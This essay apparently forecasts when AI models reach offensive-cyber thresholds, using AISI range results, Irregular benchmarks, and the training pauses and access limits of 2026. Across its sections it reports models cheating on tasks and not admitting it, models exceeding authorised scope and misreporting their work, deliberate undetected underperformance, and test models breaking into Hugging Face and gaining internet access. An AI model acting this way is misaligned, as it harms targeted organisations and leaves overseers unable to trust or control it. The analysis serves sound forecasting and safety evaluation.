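Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026, AISI gave it ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, and it finished the attack in three of them. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. On AISI's expert-level CTFs, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, so it was much more reliable on hard single problems than on a long chain of steps.

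In a long chain, a slightly better success rate on each step can greatly increase the share of attempts that reach the end. If every step has the same chance of success q, and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing all 32 steps is

$$P = q^{32}$$

A completion rate of 30% requires a q of 96.3%, and a rate of 60% requires only 98.4%.

The real steps are probably not equally hard. Under this formula, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about 22% of its attempts, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. Chance alone would produce that result about 8% of the time, so a few especially hard steps are a more likely explanation. For instance, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck.

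AISI notes that a model may stall because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan. More attempts may not help in the first case. A full-length attempt costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro could therefore make about 71 attempts for the price of one by Opus 4.6, but they would help little if the model could never complete one of the steps.

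AISI's other range at the time was Cooling Tower, which The Decoder describes as a simulation of an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by this much on The Last Ones about 18% of the time by chance. Its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Taken at face value, the rise from 30% to 60% on The Last Ones between two versions of the same model equals 4 to 8 months of progress at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

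GPT-5.5, also released in April, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as many as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from testers, GPT-5.5 would probably have been the first model to complete the range, and the threshold date would hardly have changed.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has three separately administered parts, for office work, management and research. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and it receives a goal but no hints.

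GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, Help Net Security reports. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Several news stories led with this fastest time rather than the median.

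The two Astra models have the same success rate on this range, so only time and cost still distinguish them. Both are imperfect measures of skill, because time also depends on how fast OpenAI's computers run each model, and cost also depends on the price per token.

The perfect scores also depend on the token limit. A cap of 50 million tokens, which AISI has used for its CTFs, would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they succeeded. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could still be well below 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time.

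The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A better agent program, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve performance. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, this behaviour supports OpenAI's assessment that both models meet its Critical threshold for cyber capability.

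Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, was more cautious about real networks. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

Haigh expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills during 2027, based on a lag of 4 to 6 months. Astra was released in September 2026, so open models would catch up between January and March 2027 if they match jumps in capability as quickly as they match ordinary progress.

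### Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Irregular tested the same two generations of OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, its benchmark of real software and devices. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular also ran both models on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of long, multi-stage attacks, and on 22 narrower tasks it calls Atomic Challenges.

| Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits |
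|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all | 15% | 38% | 1.2 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | Not measurable |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% | Not measurable |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | Not measurable |
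| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% | 0.0 |

The overall gains on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench equal roughly 4 to 9 months of progress at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, or 2 to 5 months at the faster pace AISI found later. METR was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Astra came out in September, so the two models are about three months apart. Astra's improvement is therefore close to the trend by AISI's newer estimate.

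The choice of earlier model also affects how large the jump looks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, at a similar or slightly lower cost per success. If the two models were about equally good, the gain to Astra took five months, counting from April, rather than three. That is an ordinary pace even by the older estimate.

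On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

### How the hardest tasks set the date of a high threshold

When a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, a model can improve quickly on most of them and still take a long time to reach 90% overall. The example below illustrates this with FrontierCyber, using invented shares of 20% Easy, 40% Medium, 30% Hard and 10% Elite tasks. The starting success rates for the first three bands are Astra's, and the rate in every band rises by an invented 0.2 logits a month.

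| Difficulty of the tasks | Months to 50% | Months to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks equally hard, starting at 36% | 3 | 14 |
| Mixed, true success rate on Elite tasks now 1% | 3 | 19 |
| Mixed, true success rate on Elite tasks now 0.1% | 3 | 24 |
| Mixed, Elite tasks impossible | 3 | Never |

All four benchmarks start at about 36% and reach 50% at almost the same time, but they reach 90% at very different times. Current scores can't distinguish the mixed cases. With one attempt at each of 20 Elite challenges, a model would most likely solve none whether its true solve rate was 1% or 0.1%.

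Irregular's totals and percentages imply that Elite challenges make up at most about 12% of the real benchmark, if Irregular counted successes the same way for both. If their share is 10% or less, a model could reach 90% without solving any of them. Otherwise, it would need to solve at least one, which may be impossible.

Irregular's difficulty labels are unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The tasks that models solve last may therefore not be the ones labelled Elite.

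The word "hardened" causes a similar problem for thresholds stated in words. AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Irregular concludes that the same model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two organisations tested different targets, so both statements can be true, but a forecast about "hardened systems" would resolve differently depending on which organisation judged it.

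### Faults, leaked answers and shortcuts

Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. A fault in its router let models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge. AISI says the models effectively started inside a compromised network, though still without login details. It plans to repair the fault and test models from one starting position outside the network and one inside.

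The result still holds for an attacker who starts inside the network, which is a realistic case to test. But nobody yet knows when a model could have solved the range as designed. If the intended first stage would have stopped half of the runs, for example, Astra's success rate would have been about 50%. The fault may also have widened the gap between the models, because a model had to notice the fault to benefit from it, and GPT-5.6 Sol may not have noticed it.

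AISI also turned off a built-in Windows protection that did not work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked the most recent security updates. These choices probably made the range easier to attack. But Zero Energy had no real users or old, neglected systems, which often give attackers a way into real networks. The NCSC thinks the range may be more secure than many live networks.

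Leaked answers raise scores on benchmarks that use published flaws. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits. The company also built a test set of new flaws because some ExploitBench answers might have been in the training data. Astra's best score on the new set was nearly 40%, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 12% using almost twice as many tokens, according to ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. The new flaws may be harder, so leaks may not explain the whole drop. But a forecaster who relied on ExploitBench would conclude that models had already mastered this kind of work.

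AISI also found that every model it checked for cheating tried to take shortcuts the task didn't allow, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those figures limit how much undetected cheating could have raised a score. If every cheating attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded and testers counted them all, its average would rise by at most 12.6 points. Astra leads by 32 points on CyScenarioBench, so cheating could explain that lead only if Astra cheated far more often than the models AISI checked.

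Changes left by earlier runs can have the same effect. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress a different model had already made on the target. Testers therefore need to reset the system between runs, or the model they test second will have an advantage.

Faults in a benchmark can also lower scores. CyberScoop describes a task that nobody could solve because AISI had misconfigured it. One such task makes little difference in a large set of CTFs, but on a range where a model must complete every step, a single impossible step keeps the completion rate at zero for every model.

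### What active defenders would change

None of AISI's three ranges had a security team that could notice an attack and respond. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system acted on the alerts. A model could therefore work for 40 hours and make many conspicuous mistakes without losing its access.

Defenders would make speed much more important. Suppose they catch an intruder once every 24 hours on average, the chance of being caught is the same at every moment, and being caught ends the attack. Then the chance of finishing an attack of t hours is

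$$P = e^{-t/24}$$

An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would succeed 53% of the time, compared with 17% for one lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median. Both models have perfect scores on the undefended range. A model would therefore have first reached a 50% threshold with GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra's release in September.

The calculation assumes that models would work the same way with defenders present. They might work more quietly, which could lower the hourly risk of detection but make the attack longer. AISI did not penalise alerts on The Last Ones, so the test gave models no incentive to learn or use quieter methods.

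Irregular's results suggest that evasion has not kept up with other skills. Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, while scores rose in every other area with room for improvement except the Elite challenges. I treat this as a warning rather than a firm finding, because the whole Atomic set has only 22 tasks and evasion is one of its three areas. If the gap is real, a jump on undefended networks may not bring forward the date for defended ones by the same amount.

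### Why the results don't identify the cause of a jump

When testers give two models the same tasks under the same conditions, a large enough difference in results shows that the newer model is better at those tasks. The comparison also gives the latest possible date at which models reached the threshold. For example, a model could solve the Zero Energy range in its faulty form by the time GPT-6 Astra was released, if not earlier.

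Like a trend fitted to release dates, the comparison can't establish why GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI could have changed several things at once. The test conditions may also differ slightly. Irregular's report on Sol gives each FrontierCyber score for the agent program that worked best. This is a sensible way to estimate what a model can do, but if different programs worked best for Sol and Astra, some of the gain could come from the program rather than the model.

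Comparing the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview narrows the possible causes of the improvement more than comparing separate models does. Unless it was due to chance, the improvement must have come from something Anthropic did to the model between the checkpoints. That could be more practice on security, more general training or fewer refusals.

Astra improved greatly at finding and exploiting flaws and at long attacks, but barely at evasion. Better general reasoning should have helped somewhat with all three, so perhaps Astra's training included little relevant to evasion. It is equally possible that half of the evasion tasks have a fault or an obstacle that neither model could overcome.

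### How long a test lasts

AISI has been designing its own cyber ranges since at least February 2025, when *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described its move away from adapting public CTFs. No model completed one of these ranges until April 2026. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview did not complete the Cooling Tower range, but the next checkpoint did within weeks.

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it the first time AISI used it as a test. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. That forecast was at least four months too late, although the router fault may account for some of the error. AISI had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year.

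The time needed to build a test explains why this can happen. Suppose a range requires a time horizon k times as long as the best model's when construction begins. If construction takes B months and the horizon doubles every D months, the finished test will stay unsolved for about

$$L = D\log_2 k - B$$

With an invented k of 8 and five months of construction, the range lasts 10 months if the doubling time is 5 months, and less than 3 months if it is about 2.6 months, AISI's faster estimate. At the faster pace, models will overtake any range with a k below about 4 before construction ends.

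Developers can make a benchmark useful for longer by including tasks far beyond current models, as Irregular did with FrontierCyber. More than 60% of its challenges remain unsolved, so it can still measure improvement. Zero Energy, by contrast, can no longer distinguish the best OpenAI models by success rate. Because many single-task benchmarks are approaching saturation, Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to score the difficulty of whole operations, some of which take experts weeks or months.

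A very hard test can't measure progress while every model scores zero. AISI reduces this problem on The Last Ones by counting completed steps, which showed progress from one model to the next long before any model finished. Zero Energy has no planned route, so there is no agreed list of steps to count, and its published results jump from no successes to all successes.

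## Paused training, restricted access and other delays in 2026

Forecasts of when models will reach a threshold usually assume that companies keep training, testing and releasing models without long interruptions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted that work several times on safety grounds, and the US government restricted access to two models. Several of the companies' interruptions followed a July incident in which OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

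An interruption can delay when a model gains a skill, when someone measures it, or when the result becomes public. The table lists the estimated delays in months.

| What stopped | For how long | Date it could move | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks after the July incident | Capability | 0 to 0.5 months |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | About 5 weeks, to 28 August | Capability of later Astra models | 0 to 1.2 months |
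| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use | 11 days, to 1 October | Capability | 0 to 0.4 months |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | About 7 weeks until its replacement | Measurement and publication | 0 to 1.5 months |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations | From 23 July | Measurement | At most the length of the halt |
| Public access to advanced cyber skills | Continuing | Measurement by ordinary users | None for AISI, possibly many months for others |
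| Foreign access to two Anthropic models | From June | Measurement abroad | None for capability |

### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the July incident. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in any research job that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more limited form and then reviewed the jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold.

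Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work during the pause. Researchers could use the time to prepare the next runs, so the pause may have delayed progress by less than two weeks.

In early August, Astra's test results caused a further delay. They were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting on 18 August.

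Those results also mean that much of Astra's skill existed about four weeks before its release on 3 September. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It does not give the release date it originally planned, so nobody outside the company can calculate the full delay.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. If the hold began when news of the incident came out, around 22 July, it lasted just over five weeks. OpenAI says the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so this hold could have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra or its successors, but not GPT-6 Astra.

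The September pause was shorter but stopped more kinds of work. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. OpenAI did so because a research model had gained limited internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The halt to internal use may also have slowed research that relied on those models.

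Even if OpenAI recovered none of the lost time, the five-week hold and the September pause together would put later Astra models only about a month and a half behind schedule. A two-week pause has too small an effect to see in a trend. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, it would leave the time horizon about 7% shorter than without the pause, and the uncertainty in that doubling time changes a year's growth by far more.

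Repeated pauses would matter more because they would slow the rate of progress. If OpenAI lost 11 days every three months and never caught up, its doubling time would rise from 4.7 to about 5.3 months. A target four doublings away would then take about two and a half months longer to reach.

A delay in training does not always delay a published result, because the tester may not be ready either:

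$$\text{result date} = \max(\text{model ready},\ \text{test ready}) + \text{time to test and report}$$

If GPT-6 Astra was ready a month before the Zero Energy range, a two-week pause would not have delayed the result, which had to wait for the range anyway. If the range was ready first, the pause would have delayed the result by up to two weeks.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July and also paused some training environments. Halting the evaluations delays measurement without making the model less capable. Pausing the environments can delay the skill itself, but only to the extent that the model would have learned it there.

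### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what kind of work it had done. A model can behave in these ways and still be highly skilled at security.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about seven weeks after OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. That overstates the delay, since OpenAI might not have released GPT-6.1 Astra on the day of the decision.

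The decision did not change the threshold date for Zero Energy, because GPT-6 Astra could already solve the range. It could have changed the date for a threshold that GPT-6 Astra had not reached. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports OpenAI's own test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, which runs web programs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%. If scores rose steadily in logits between the two releases, models reached 50% in early November, so GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have scored below 50% if OpenAI had released it in early October.

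The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 50.5% on the same test, at a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's price per token. If OpenAI had held back Astra too but released Sol, a model would still have passed 50% in November.

A rough check using these results shows no sign that the summer's pauses slowed progress. The score rose by 0.9 logits from September to November, while AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months implies a rise of 0.4 to 0.7 logits over the same period. OpenAI had earlier reported a best score of nearly 40% for GPT-6 Astra on a similar set, and measured from that score the gain is about 0.5 logits, which is still within that range.

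Results from other tests differ on how much the model improved. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi interprets Irregular's results as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The pauses could explain this, but the benchmark's remaining challenges could also simply be too hard for either model. All 15 of the hardest challenges remained unsolved.

### The lasting cost of tighter security

OpenAI's new safeguards may delay later models as much as the pauses did. Its automated monitors watch models as they train and work, and use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they watch. If total computing power is fixed and the monitors cover all of that activity, about 83% of the power remains for training and other work.

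Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of the effect of training compute implies that a fall in compute to 83% would shorten the software horizon by about 8%, or a little over half a month of progress at AISI's doubling time. Monitoring would therefore delay progress about as much as the two-week pause. This estimate is probably too high, because monitors do not cover every part of training and OpenAI could buy more chips. The delay would also happen only once, unless monitoring takes a growing share of the compute.

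OpenAI also decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had used a vast amount of computing power to run agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection.

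Lack of internet access could slow progress on tasks where a model must find information or tools online. It should matter less for Zero Energy, which AISI ran offline. A developer can also copy software and documents into a closed training environment, although preparing them takes time. No published comparison shows how much the restriction lowers cyber scores.

### Why the public version may score lower

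Ordinary users cannot get the version of a model that AISI tests. OpenAI says AISI ran its cyber-range tests without the classifiers that detect and block risky security requests. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI limited the public model to defensive work, such as checking code, and blocked it from creating exploits.

OpenAI offers vetted users several levels of access between the public version and full access. Its programme for defenders includes Daybreak Blue, which supports defensive work, and the more permissive Daybreak Red. thezvi quotes OpenAI's plan to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals of cybersecurity requests only to a smaller group separately approved for Daybreak Red.

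The scores OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra on 1 September were obtained with Daybreak Blue access. Scores on the same tasks would probably be lower with the default version and might be higher with fewer restrictions.

Refusals hurt performance most on long tasks, because a model has more opportunities to refuse. If one refusal ends the attempt, a refusal rate of 2% per step would end almost half of all attempts at a 32-step range, but only about 6% to 8% of attempts at a CTF with three or four steps.

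Automated monitors can have the same effect. If OpenAI's monitor flags a possible unauthorised action, a person using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review it and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API, which outside testers often use, stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor may sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. An outsider could easily mistake such a stop for a limit of the model's skill.

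Stricter safeguards can make a better model look worse. GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed its predecessor in OpenAI's test, but Infobae reports that the public version is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. A trend fitted to scores from public versions could therefore show a decline in cyber skill between September and November.

The effect could be large for testers who try to get around refusals. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Suppose each model refused the same share of tasks on CyScenarioBench and otherwise performed as well as it did for Irregular. Sol's score would fall from 27% to 11%, and Astra's from 59% to 5%. The newer model would score less than half as much, although it is about twice as good when it does not refuse. (This combines two unrelated tests, so the exact figures are only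 an illustration.)

A version trained to refuse less only partly solves the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant of Sol that refuses less and has extra training in finding and exploiting flaws. If it outscores Sol, the improvement could come from either change. To measure the effect of refusals alone, testers need the same model with its safeguards on and off.

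A model with no safeguards may still hide some of its ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when instructed to, and thezvi sees possible signs of similar behaviour in some outside tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Such behaviour cannot have lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy, because the model completed every run.

Restricted public access causes almost no delay for a forecast that resolves on AISI's results. If the forecast requires an ordinary user to reproduce the score, the delay lasts until the company relaxes its limits or an open-weight model can match the score. Waiting for an open-weight model could take four to seven months if AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag continues to hold.

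### Government limits on release

A government can restrict access even when a company is willing to provide it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an export-control directive that the US Commerce Department issued to Anthropic in June. The directive required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

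The directive restricted who could use the models, but Anthropic could continue to train their successors, so the direct effect on the capability date was about zero. A long ban could still slow later training by reducing the company's income.

The effect on measurement depends on who does the testing. AISI is British, so a similar directive could keep a model from it until the US grants a licence. However, the Commerce Department authorised release to some trusted partners. If AISI has an exemption, its results may arrive on time while a university in another country waits indefinitely for access.

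Export controls on closed models also do little to stop people from downloading open-weight ones. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July assessment by AISI and its US counterpart of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive tasks.

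Open models had caught up by the standard of a single success, but K3 was still well behind the best closed models in reliability. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 and completed all 32 in six or seven runs out of ten. On ExploitBench, K3 never managed to run its own commands on any of the 41 targets, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

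The comparison also overstates what the public can do with the closed models, because the testers had disabled those models' safeguards. An open-weight model with moderate skill may help an ordinary attacker more than a stronger closed model that refuses.

Unlike export controls on finished models, future rules that require stronger containment before training could delay the development of more capable models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how organisations deploy and contain models. The July incident happened during a company's own tests, so a limit on public release would not have helped.

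### How much delay a deliberate slowdown would bring

By late September, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had both asked AI companies to slow development. Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reports that President Trump, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected the idea.

Competition is the main reason to expect little delay, since a rival can reach the threshold instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke in August of the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were nearly level in general capability on Epoch AI's index, thezvi reports. The models may differ in security skill, but the index suggests that a pause by either company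 would have delayed the frontier very little.

Short pauses also seem to do little, since cyber progress in 2026 still outran AISI's forecasts although OpenAI stopped training twice.

The events of 2026 are a poor test of a deliberate slowdown because OpenAI's pauses were short and left some of its work running, and its rivals did not all stop at the same time. People who favour a joint slowdown can accept that these pauses had almost no effect and still expect a longer, joint one to work.

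Four quantities determine the delay. Suppose a company pauses for P months, and the paused work would have produced a share s of its progress. It later makes up a share c of the loss, and its closest active rival is g months behind. The date for the best model then moves by

$$\text{delay} = \min\big(s\,(1-c)\,P,\ g\big)$$

For a joint pause, g is the gap between the companies taking part and the best developer outside it. The cases below use invented numbers.

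| Slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|
| One company stops all training for 6 months, with an equally good rival | None |
| One company stops all training for 6 months, with a rival 1 month behind | 1 month |
| All companies stop their largest runs for 6 months, which costs half of their progress, and later make up a third of the loss | 2 months |
| All closed developers stop all training for 12 months, with open-weight developers 5 months behind | 5 months |
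| All developers stop all training for 12 months and make up none of the loss | 12 months |

The fourth case may underestimate the delay, because developers of open models may progress more slowly once they have no stronger closed model to imitate.

Companies may make up much of the time lost to a training pause if they keep buying chips and improving their methods during it. They could then restart with larger training runs than were possible before. The lost time would be harder to make up if the pause also limited new computing power or smaller experiments.

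The main disagreement is over whether enough developers would take part in a pause. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most large training runs, but if either country stayed out, a major competitor could continue training.
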